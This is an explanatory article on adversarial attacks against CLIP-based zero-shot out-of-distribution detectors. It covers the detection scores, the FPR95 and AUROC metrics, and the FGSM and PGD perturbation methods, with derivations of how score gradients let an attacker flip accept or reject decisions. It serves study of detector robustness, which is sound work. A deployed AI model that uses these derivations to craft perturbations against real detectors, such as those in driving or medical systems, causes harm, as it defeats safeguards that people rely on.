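# Adversarial attacks on zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP-style models

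## What is zero-shot out-of-distribution detection, and what counts as an attack on it?

Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to any class on a list, given only the class names and no task-specific training on images of those classes. Images that belong to one of the classes are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD) and should be rejected. Most of these systems build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small change to the image, computed to reverse the system's decision to accept or reject it.

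A classifier needs a way to reject images because it otherwise always chooses a label from its list, even when none fits. Suppose an app names the breed of a pet, and a user photographs a train. The classifier compares the photograph with each breed on its list and converts the comparisons into probabilities that add up to one. The list has no entry for "none of these", so the app reports the breed with the highest probability, however poor the match. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree classified as a bird. Such a mistake is harmless in a pet app, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to a driving system that misclassifies an unidentified obstacle as an ordinary object, and to diagnostic software that confuses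 a lesion with normal tissue.

### How CLIP classifies from names alone

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Image and text embeddings lie in the same space, so the cosine of the angle between them can measure how well an image and a text match.

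CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives N × N values. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. This is what "contrastive" means in CLIP's full name, Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training.

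A trained CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes each class name into a short sentence, and the text encoder embeds the sentences once. For pets, Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." The last words help because a label such as "boxer" could otherwise mean an athlete. The image encoder then embeds each new photograph, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence embedding is most similar. The user can switch to a new task by changing the list of class names. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, this method reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures on which ResNet-50 was trained.

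### Outside the list, not outside the training data

In older research, the "distribution" was that of the training images, and an OOD image was one from outside it. That definition does not work for CLIP, because its 400 million captioned training images almost certainly include many trains, yet the pet app should still reject a train. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes named in the user's texts, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data or how well CLIP generalises. Ming and colleagues had adopted the same definition two years earlier.

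The same photograph can therefore be OOD for the pet app and ID for an app that identifies vehicles, even if both use the same model weights. Broad pretraining also makes rejection more necessary. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that an encoder that represents so many open-world concepts will need an "other" answer almost whenever someone applies it to a closed list of classes.

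"Zero-shot" refers to the absence of ID images. In the neighbouring few-shot setting the developer supplies a handful of example pictures per class.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector reduces each image to one number, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. By convention a higher score here means "more in-distribution", so the detector accepts the image if the score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. The usual CLIP scores are functions of the similarities between the image and the class sentences. Ming and colleagues set the threshold so that a large share of ID images, typically 95%, lies above it. (Somebody therefore needs a sample of ID images to find that point, even in a zero-shot system.)

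FPR95 is one of two measures of how well a score separates ID images from foreign ones. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where 95% of ID images pass. ID is the "positive" class, so a false positive is a foreign image that passes. For example, if the test images are 20 photographs of pets, which are ID, and 10 of other things, the threshold is set so that 19 of the 20 pets pass. If two of the 10 foreign images also pass, FPR95 is 20%.

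AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so it does not depend on any one threshold. The 20 pets and 10 foreign images form 200 pairs. Suppose eight of the foreign images score below every pet, one outscores 4 pets and one outscores 12. Then 16 pairs are in the wrong order and 184 are in the right order, so AUROC is 92%. Guessing would give 50%. A value below 50% means that OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

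Ming and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 99.62% and an FPR95 of 1.70% when the list was the breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset and the foreign images came from four collections of species, scenes and textures. The same CLIP model scored 90.77% and 42.74% when the list was the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both numbers are worth checking, because a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still accept about two in five foreign images.

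The difficulty of the test also depends on how closely the foreign images resemble the listed classes. Images that have little in common with those classes are called far OOD, and images that resemble them are called near OOD. In the usual example, the listed classes come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that include mammals, fish, flowers and vehicles. Pictures of house-number digits from the SVHN dataset are then far OOD, and pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, deer, ships and trucks, are near OOD. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained an AUROC of 99.6% with CLIP on the far task and 94.8% on the near one. They gave CLIP the names of the foreign classes as well as the listed ones, which most users could not do. For comparison, the researchers sorted CIFAR pictures by hand and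 scored roughly 96% on the near task, in an easier set-up where they had only ten classes to remember.

### Perturbations and how attackers compute them

All of these figures are for unaltered images. An adversarial perturbation δ is a set of small changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values of an image x. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes "small" precise by fixing in advance which perturbations are allowed. The most common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a perturbation budget ε. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value by one level, for example from 120 to 121. A common budget in tests on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

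The size of the budget affects how much a result proves. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) object that some defences had been tested only at 1/255, although images changed by 8/255 still look the same to people. A detector that fails at 1/255 is fragile, but surviving that test doesn't rule out failure at a larger budget that people still wouldn't notice.

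To find a good perturbation, attackers use the gradient, which tells them for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower some quantity that the model computes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. With J as the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y, the attacked image is

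x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full ε, however small the gradient is.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))].

The symbol Π stands for projection, which is applied after each step and moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. With a budget of 4/255, a value that began at 120 must stay between 116 and 124.

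The repetition makes PGD much more effective than FGSM. When Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, FGSM succeeded 59% of the time and PGD 99.9%. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. Their evidence comes from small classifiers of digits and CIFAR images, not from CLIP, but PGD has become the standard test for both kinds of model.

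Computing the gradient requires the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has the target's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack the attacker computes the perturbation on other models and tries the result on the target, in the hope that it transfers. (Some authors also use "black-box" for attackers who send the target many queries and watch the answers.)

The difference between the two is small for CLIP. OpenAI published the weights, so *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) assumes that attackers can work on CLIP itself, while any defence that a company adds at test time usually stays private. Inkawhich and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory add that few organisations can train models of this size and that downloads concentrate on a handful of them. An attacker who does not know which model a target uses can therefore make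 a good guess. The developer may still keep the class list private, even when the weights are public.

### Two directions of attack

An attacker can try to cause either of two detection errors. An ID→OOD attack alters an in-distribution image until its score drops below the detector's threshold, while an OOD→ID attack alters an out-of-distribution image until its score rises above the threshold. Inkawhich and colleagues call these outcomes a "silent false negative" and a "silent false positive", respectively.

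In the pet app, an ID→OOD attack makes the app reject a clear photograph of a beagle as "not a pet on my list". In a car that hands control to the driver when it meets an unfamiliar scene, the same attack would force a handover on an ordinary road. In an OOD→ID attack, an obstacle that should have triggered the warning passes as familiar, and the system continues with a class name that cannot be right. Which attack is worse depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person reviews the rejected images, ID→OOD attacks waste that person's time, but images from an OOD→ID attack never reach the reviewer.

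In the small example above, if an OOD→ID attack lifts the eight low-scoring foreign images above every pet, only 24 of the 200 pairs remain in the right order, so AUROC falls from 92% to 12%. FPR95 rises from 20% to 100%. An experimenter can also attack only the ID images, or both groups at once, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did in separate tests. An AUROC "under attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images the attacker was allowed to change.

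### Attacking the score and attacking the label

Most research on adversarial images studies attacks on the class label rather than on the detector. A label attack on CLIP looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss for the true label y, given the user's class sentences. It might make CLIP label the beagle a Persian cat. Both classes are on the user's list, so the detector may still accept the image with a high score.

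A score attack leaves the label out of the calculation. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, applied repeated gradient-sign steps to the OOD score itself. With S for the score and a projection added to keep within the budget, each step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ ± α · sign(∇S(xₜ))],

with a plus sign to make a foreign image look listed and a minus sign to make a listed image look foreign. The label attack has no direct counterpart in the OOD→ID direction, because a foreign image has no correct label on the list from which to push it away.

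Lorenz and colleagues distinguish adversarial images that attack only the underlying classifier from those that aim to fool the OOD detector. Their experiments use label attacks, which alter an ID image so that the classifier mislabels it, and measure whether a detector flags the altered image as abnormal. Rejection counts as a success in that test, since the image would otherwise go through with a wrong label. In a test of an ID→OOD attack, rejection counts as a failure, because the altered photograph still shows a beagle and the detector should have accepted it. Two papers can therefore both report "adversarial robustness" of an OOD detector while counting opposite verdicts on the same picture as correct. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction and notes that CLIP-based OOD methods mainly address foreign content,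 not adversarial manipulation.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that several supposedly robust detectors had been tested only against attacks on the classifier, which is a weak test of the detector. They call the alternative an end-to-end attack, which computes its gradient through the detector's final score. The same objection applies to evaluations of CLIP detectors that perturb images only to change the winning class name. Those perturbations aren't designed to change the detector's score, so an unchanged score is poor evidence that the detector would resist an attack that is.

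## How do these detectors turn image–text similarity into a score?

CLIP gives a detector one cosine similarity between the image and each text. Detectors differ in which texts they compare with the image and in how they combine these similarities into an OOD score.

A cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, but Ming and colleagues found that CLIP's similarities nearly always fall between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the pet app lists four breeds. A photograph of a beagle has a similarity of 0.30 to the beagle sentence and 0.20 to each of the other three. A photograph of a train has similarities of 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The two photographs' highest similarities differ by only 0.08, or 4% of the cosine's full range. An attacker who can shift similarities by that much can make one photograph score like the other.

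### In-words and out-words

In 2021 Fort and colleagues gave CLIP two lists of words: in-words for the listed classes and out-words for the foreign ones. Fort later wrote the score as the best match among the in-words minus the best match among the out-words:

S(x) = max z(x, in-word) − max z(x, out-word),

where z is CLIP's similarity between the image and the word. Suppose "train" is an out-word, with a similarity of 0.30 to the train photograph and 0.15 to the beagle. The beagle then scores 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the train scores 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08.

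The formula in the 2021 paper is different. It applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. The score, p, is the sum of these probabilities over the in-words. Fort treats the two formulas as the same construction, and they are closely related. The log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), equal the logarithm of the summed in-word exponentials minus the logarithm of the summed out-word exponentials. When one word dominates each sum, this is almost exactly the highest in-word similarity minus the highest out-word similarity.

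Much of Fort and colleagues' success with CIFAR-100 as the list came from out-words. Without them, AUROC fell from nearly 95% to 69.5% on the near task, and from more than 99% to 93.1% on the far task, where the only out-word was "number".

### Maximum concept matching

Because users rarely have such out-words, Ming and colleagues built a score from the listed names alone, called maximum concept matching (MCM). With sᵢ as the image's similarity to class i,

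S(x) = maxᵢ [exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

where the sum runs over all K listed classes. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax reacts to differences, and a smaller τ exaggerates them. At τ = 1 the beagle scores e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + 3e^0.20) = 0.269 and the train scores 0.254. The lowest possible score with four classes is 0.25, for an image that matches all of them equally. At τ = 0.01 the same two photographs score 0.9999 and 0.711.

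Ming and colleagues set τ to 1, although the smaller temperature widens the gap between the two images' scores from 0.015 to 0.29. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so a wider gap does not improve either metric by itself. The temperature matters because it changes which images score highest.

At τ = 1, the exponents are so small that the score is very close to (1/K) · (1 + (s_max − s_mean)/τ), so MCM ranks images by how far the best match exceeds the average match. As τ approaches zero, the ranking depends instead on how far the best match exceeds the second-best match, so an ID image that resembles two listed classes can wrongly get a low score. For example, a dog with similarities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.50 at τ = 0.01, well below the train's 0.711. At τ = 1, it scores 0.262, above the train's 0.254.

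The measurements are consistent with this account. Ming and colleagues tried the lead over the runner-up alone as a score on ImageNet and got an AUROC of 70.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM. They also found similar performance for every τ from 0.5 to 100, as expected if the score ranks images by nearly the same quantity at all these temperatures. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, varied τ from 0.001 to 2 in a related score. Performance improved as τ rose to about 0.1, then levelled off.

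A simpler score would be the largest similarity, without the softmax. It works very well on a short list of distinctive classes. For the pet breeds, Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 0.14% without the softmax and 1.70% with it. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the softmax does better, with an FPR95 of 42.7% compared with 69.1% without it. The softmax gives a lower score to an image that matches every class about equally well. For example, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.29 has the same largest similarity as the beagle, but its MCM score at τ = 1 is only 0.252. Foreign images tend to have flat profiles of this kind.

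Ming and colleagues also proved a theorem about the softmax. It assumes that, for foreign images, the similarities to the classes other than the best match lie on average within δ of the runner-up's. The softmax then cannot raise the false positive rate as long as τ exceeds

T = λ(K − 1)(λ′ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1),

where λ is the threshold with the softmax, λ′ is the threshold without it, and s₂ is the runner-up's similarity. To check the condition, they took 100 ImageNet classes as the list and plant photographs from iNaturalist as the foreign images. They estimated λ = 0.011, λ′ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s₂ = 0.23, which gives T ≈ 0.65, so τ = 1 passes. The check is fragile, though. With λ = 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, T would be about 1.25 and τ = 1 would fail. The measured result on the same images is better evidence: the softmax cut FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

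MCM has the same form as maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard score for ordinary classifiers, but the two behave differently. When Ming and colleagues trained a classification layer on the image features of the larger CLIP-L, ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.1%, but detection got worse. FPR95 was 53.7% with MSP on the trained classifier, against 38.2% with MCM. They argue that ordinary classifier training pushes one class far above the rest, even for out-of-distribution images, and the softmax then exaggerates this false confidence. This happens less with CLIP because its similarities are closer together before the softmax.

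*A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends MCM to two environments with different class lists. It adds a second softmax term, weighted by how well the environments align.

### Negative labels

The train photograph matches the word "train" better than any breed, but MCM cannot use this because "train" is not on the list. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which brings back words from outside the list without requiring the user to predict the foreign classes. NegLabel takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 least similar to the listed classes.

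NegLabel chooses its negative labels by embedding each candidate word and computing its cosine similarity to every class name. It negates these similarities to get distances, then takes their 5th percentile for each word. This value is close to the distance from the nearest class, but a single unusual class name cannot determine the result. NegLabel keeps the words with the largest values. The selection uses no images, so the method remains zero-shot.

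The score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the listed classes:

S(x) = Σ_listed exp(sᵢ/τ) / [Σ_listed exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ_negative exp(sⱼ/τ)].

This is the 2021 in-word score with automatically chosen out-words. If "train" is the only negative label, the similarities used above give the train photograph a score of about 0.0005 at τ = 0.01, compared with 0.711 under MCM, while the beagle's score stays above 0.9999. The formula also sums over all listed classes instead of taking the largest, so a husky photograph that also closely matches "malamute" keeps a high score because both breeds add to the sum.

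Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why using so many words helps. In the model, every negative label has the same chance of matching an image, and that chance is slightly higher for foreign images. Suppose the chances are 1% for ID images and 1.2% for foreign ones. With 100 words, ID images average 1 match and foreign images 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the counts overlap almost completely. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 120 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the counts overlap much less. Real words do not match independently (an image that matches "train" probably matches "railway" too), so the true gain is smaller.

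A longer list also raises the risk that some negative label happens to fit an ID image. NegLabel limits the effect of such matches by splitting the labels into groups, computing a score within each group and averaging the scores. With ImageNet as the ID dataset and four OOD datasets, it reached an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%.

The choice of out-words can also hurt detection. Lee and colleagues added the name of the whole category to the out-words, such as "pet" for a list of pet breeds, and detection became much worse on all four datasets they tried. A photograph of a beagle matches "pet" well, so the word takes probability away from the correct class. Avoiding words close in meaning to those on the list prevents this, but leaves few words that fit a near-OOD image.

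Other methods get their negative labels from a language model. As Li and colleagues describe it, EOE prompts the model for categories that look like each listed class, such as three that resemble a horse. This is almost the opposite of NegLabel's rule. *NegAS* (2026) also uses a language model to propose words, but keeps those least similar to the class names. It applies them to object detection, where the system must find the objects in an image as well as name them.

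### Learned negatives and negatives from test images

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) trains a model to recognize mismatches between images and text instead of collecting words for them. CLIPN adds a second text encoder and a set of learnable "no" prompts. One training loss teaches the model to match images with "no" prompts, and another pushes the ordinary and "no" texts apart in meaning. CLIPN then classifies an image as ID or OOD using one of two rules, "competing-to-win" or "agreeing-to-differ". Neither rule needs a threshold, so the user does not have to collect ID images to set one.

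CLIPN requires additional training on CC-3M, a large set of captioned images. Miyai and colleagues still count it as zero-shot because, once trained, it works on new class lists without further images. They consider its performance comparable to that of few-shot methods.

AdaNeg (2024) adapts its negatives to the OOD images it receives. According to Li and colleagues, it stores actual OOD images in a memory bank and derives its negatives from them, so the negatives fit the OOD content better than a fixed word list does. Li and colleagues treat the memory bank as part of training, while other comparisons list AdaNeg as training-free. They disagree about whether storing images during use counts as training.

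ANTS (CVPR 2026) picks out test images that appear to be out-of-distribution and uses a multimodal language model to describe them. The descriptions become negative sentences. For near OOD, it adds names of things that look like the listed classes. A weighted score combines the two kinds of text. In one example, a photograph from a near-OOD set received a confidence of 0.95 for the added label "quesadilla" and 0.001 for "burrito", its best match on the ImageNet list. In another, a picture of an iceberg matched several sentences about icebergs, while the listed class "polar bear" got 0.0001.

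An earlier method, ZOC (2022), also generated negative labels for the images at hand. It used a trained captioner to propose words for each image, but Jiang and colleagues note that it performs poorly with long class lists such as ImageNet's.

Adaptive detectors depend on picking the right images to learn from, and they will sometimes pick ID images by mistake. When the share of ID images among those ANTS took to be OOD rose from 10% to 90%, AUROC on far OOD fell only from 96.1% to 93.6%. Anyone who can send images to such a detector can influence its list of negatives, but this test does not measure how much damage images chosen to do harm could cause.

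### Three properties of the embedding space

All these scores rely on regularities in where CLIP places images and texts. Lee and colleagues, who also tested detectors with noisy images and reworded prompts, describe three such regularities. They use ImageNet as the list, and most of their evidence comes from the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

Images from the listed classes are, on average, most similar to the sentence for their own class. Lee and colleagues report a mean similarity of 0.51 to the correct class and 0.22 to the best wrong one, and say that only a small fraction of images match a wrong class better. A higher mean for the correct class is plausible, but the reported figures are doubtful. A mean of 0.51 is well above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues observed. They also measured 67% accuracy for the same model on the same classes, so a wrong class matched best for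 about a third of the images.

Images from listed classes also tend to have a higher largest similarity to the class names than images from other classes. Lee and colleagues compared ImageNet with the iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures collections and found that this similarity was higher for ImageNet than for any of the other four. The distributions overlap, so the largest similarity alone is a weak score when the list of classes is long.

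The remaining property is that subtracting an image's similarity to an out-word, such as "an unrelated object", from its best match with the list increases the difference between the average scores of listed and foreign images. This does not guarantee less overlap, so Lee and colleagues also plotted the scores with and without OOD prompts, and the overlap shrank for all four collections. With as many OOD prompts as classes, their detector averaged an FPR95 of 32.9% on these collections, compared with 42.7% for MCM using the same version of CLIP. This property probably has the best support of the three, because NegLabel's results agree with it.

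### How well the detectors do on natural images

The table gives results from the ANTS paper, which used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 66.9% | 82.9% | 89.1% | 46.7% |
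| NegLabel | 76.9% | 68.2% | 93.3% | 27.3% |
| AdaNeg | 76.7% | 67.5% | 96.4% | 17.3% |
| ANTS | 82.2% | 61.0% | 96.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the progress on far OOD since MCM came from adding negatives of any kind, and AdaNeg's memory bank added a further gain. The memory bank hardly helped on near OOD, where ANTS's AUROC of 82.2% is the first clear improvement on NegLabel. This matches the best result in the same comparison from a method trained on labelled ImageNet images.

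The far average combines very different results. ANTS accepts 0.8% of iNaturalist images but 28.9% of OpenImage-O images. Papers also define "near" and "far" differently, and Li and colleagues count both collections as near OOD. Results also depend on the length of the list. With ten ImageNet classes on the list and foreign images from 20 similar classes, such as dogs against wolves, MCM reaches an AUROC of 98.7%.

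On a long list, near-OOD detection is therefore weak before any attack. Even ANTS accepts about three in five near-OOD images. An attack that made ANTS accept every OOD image would raise its FPR95 by 39 percentage points on the near-OOD datasets and by 85 on the far-OOD ones.

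## Why can a tiny chosen change move the score when random noise cannot?

CLIP's similarities lie so close together that a shift of a few hundredths can move an image's score across the threshold. Random noise rarely causes such a shift because it raises some pixel values and lowers others without regard to the score, so most of the effects cancel. An attacker picks the sign of every change so that the effects add up. Because an image has more than a hundred thousand pixel values, these chosen changes can move the score much further than random noise of the same size.

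### Turning the embedding

MCM, NegLabel and the other scores described so far depend on the image only through the cosines between its embedding z and the text embeddings. Two photographs with the same embedding therefore get the same score, however different they look to a person. (AdaNeg and similar detectors also draw on earlier test images, a complication that comes up below.)

A cosine depends on the direction of z, not its length, so the attacker only has to rotate z. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can adjust to do this. The embedding in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP has 512 coordinates, as Ming and colleagues note, so there are 294 adjustable values for each coordinate.

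In the pet app with four breeds, the train photograph had similarities of 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and an MCM score of 0.254 at τ = 1. The beagle scored 0.269. Suppose the threshold is 0.26, so that the app accepts the beagle and rejects the train. The train passes once its best similarity s satisfies

exp(s) / [exp(s) + 3 exp(0.20)] = 0.26,

which gives s ≈ 0.253. A rise of 0.033 in one similarity is enough. In angles, the embedding has to turn from 77.3 degrees away from the best class sentence to 75.4 degrees away, a rotation of about two degrees. An attack on the beagle goes the other way. Its best similarity has to fall from 0.30 to 0.253, which takes a rotation of just under three degrees.

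These figures assume that the other three similarities stay at 0.20. In practice they would probably rise too, because sentences about different breeds are likely to have similar embeddings, so turning towards one also means turning towards the others. If every pair of class sentences had a cosine of 0.8, the shortest rotation that gets the train accepted would be about 3.6 degrees. If the sentences were at right angles to one another, it would be 1.6 degrees, because the best rotation would also lower the other three similarities slightly.

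### Which way to turn

The attacker finds the right rotation from the gradient of the score with respect to z, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For MCM, let k be the class with the best match, tⱼ the embedding of class sentence j, scaled to length one, and pⱼ the softmax probability of class j. The score S is then p_k. Suppose for the moment that z also has length one, so that each similarity sⱼ is simply the dot product z · tⱼ. Taking logarithms,

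log S = s_k/τ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

The gradient of s_k is t_k, and the gradient of the last term is (1/τ) Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ. The gradient of S is S times the gradient of log S, so

∇S = (p_k/τ)(t_k − Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ).

The sum includes class k itself. Separating that term gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

∇S = [p_k(1 − p_k)/τ](t_k − r),

where r is the average of the other class embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. To raise the score, the attacker moves the embedding towards the sentence for the best class and away from the average of the rest. To lower it, the attacker moves the embedding the opposite way.

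Real embeddings do not have length one, and stretching z leaves every cosine unchanged. The exact gradient therefore leaves out the part of this vector parallel to z and divides the rest by the length of z. In the train example the correction is small, because z is nearly at right angles to t_k − r.

The other scores have gradients of the same kind. The score that Fort attacked is the best in-word match minus the best out-word match, so its gradient direction in embedding space is the embedding of that in-word minus the embedding of that out-word. In each case, applying the chain rule backward through the layers of the image encoder gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel value rises.

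A low temperature does not necessarily make a detector easier to attack, despite the factor 1/τ. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) treats MSP on CLIP as MCM with the model's default scaling, which multiplies the similarities by 100 and so corresponds to τ = 0.01. At that setting the train's score is about 100 times as sensitive to its best similarity as it is at τ = 1, but the threshold moves too. The same increase in similarity lifts the score from 0.254 to 0.26 at τ = 1 and from 0.711 to 0.985 at τ = 0.01. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient also does not depend on the gradient's overall size. The temperature does change r, because all the other classes count almost equally at τ = 1, while the closest rivals dominate at τ = 0.01.

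An evaluation that attacks only the raw score can make a detector look more robust than it is, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the score is very confident. At τ = 0.01 the beagle scores 0.9999, so 1 − p_k is tiny and the gradient is close to zero. With a slightly larger gap between the similarities, a computer may round the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack stalls. The attacker can avoid this by using the log-odds, log p_k − log(1 − p_k), which rank images in the same order as p_k. Their rate of change with s_k is 1/τ however confident the detector is.

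### Adding up and cancelling out

If each of 100 pixel values can move the score up or down by one unit, an attacker who chooses all 100 directions can move it by 100 units. Random noise typically moves it by only 10 units, the square root of 100, because most of the changes cancel out.

The general case works the same way. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the score at pixel value i. For small changes δᵢ, the score moves by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. With a budget of ε per value, the largest possible increase is

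ε Σ |gᵢ|,

and the attacker reaches it by moving every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the FGSM step. If the signs are random instead, the average change is zero and its typical size, the standard deviation, is

ε √(Σ gᵢ²),

or ε times the Euclidean length of g.

How much more a chosen change moves the score than random noise of the same size depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the image. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, the ratio is √(2d/π) for d pixel values, or about 310 for d = 150,528. The ratio reaches its maximum of √d, about 388, when every entry has the same magnitude. If only 1% of the pixel values influenced the score, it would fall to about 31.

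The train's score has to rise by about 0.006. If a chosen change of one level per pixel value is just enough to do this, a random change of one level typically moves the score by 0.00002. To match the attack, random noise would have to move each value by 310 levels, which is more than the range from 0 to 255 allows. Even a random change five times as effective as a typical one, which comes up about once in 3.5 million tries, has less than 2% of the attack's effect.

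Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in much the same way when they introduced FGSM, saying that many tiny changes that all push in one direction add up to a large one. The ratio is smaller for images with fewer pixel values, falling to about 44 for a 32 by 32 image. Consistent with this, Fort found that detectors resist attack better at lower resolution.

A similar cancellation happens in the embedding space. The attacker needs to rotate the train's embedding by about two degrees in a particular direction. A two-degree rotation in a random direction, among 512 dimensions, would typically change its best similarity by only about 0.0015, a twentieth of what the attacker needs. Real CLIP embeddings do not fill all 512 dimensions evenly, so the true figure could be higher. Noise also seems to rotate the embedding only slightly. *PISA* (2026), a paper on object detection,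 cites earlier work by Cheng, Liang and Tan showing that the ResNet versions of CLIP produce highly similar features for clean images and images with Gaussian noise. But *PISA*'s own comparison suggests that ResNet-50 resists noise better than ViT-B/16, the version used in most OOD experiments.

The linear argument gives the ratio between the two effects but not the size of either. Both could be negligible, so only an experiment can show whether one level is enough to fool a real detector. The argument also weakens as the budget grows:

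- The gradient changes as the image moves, which is why PGD recomputes it after every step.
- The best class may switch along the way.
- An MCM score cannot rise above 1 or fall below 1/K for K classes, so the gains have to stop somewhere.
- Strong random noise no longer cancels. Its second-order effect grows with ε² and does not average to zero, and enough noise hides the object altogether.

### What the noise tests measured

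Lee and colleagues concluded from their tests that CLIP-based detection is robust to noisy images but fragile to reworded prompts. They reused the model, class list and foreign collections from their study of the embedding space, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs as the ID images and about 36,000 foreign ones. The detector, MCM at τ = 1 with added OOD prompts, averaged an AUROC of 92.6% on clean images.

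In their image test, Lee and colleagues applied three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and three kinds of blur (defocus, motion and Gaussian) at increasing severity to both ID and OOD images. AUROC stayed stable or declined slowly under most of them, including Gaussian noise and most of the blurs. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused a more noticeable drop at high severity. They plot these results as curves and do not state how many points of AUROC were lost.

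In the prompt test, Lee and colleagues reworded the ID prompts and left the OOD prompts alone. They replaced words and class labels with synonyms, paraphrased whole prompts and changed the sentence structure. For each new set, they measured how far the text embeddings had moved from the originals and how much AUROC had changed. The correlation between the two was about −0.42, so AUROC tended to fall as the embeddings moved further away. This relationship is moderate, with distance accounting for about 18% of the variation in AUROC changes. The correlation does not measure the size of a typical loss, which they describe only as sometimes substantial.

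Lee and colleagues also varied the length and vocabulary of the OOD prompts. Detection of iNaturalist images was best with moderately complex prompts, while detection of Textures images could get worse as prompts grew longer. The share of unique words also affected detection, though not always in the same direction. They take this as evidence of vulnerability to "text perturbations", including malicious ones, but acknowledge that their prompt changes were not direct adversarial attacks. The results show that a developer should choose prompts carefully. They are weaker evidence about attackers, who can usually submit an image but cannot edit the developer's prompts.

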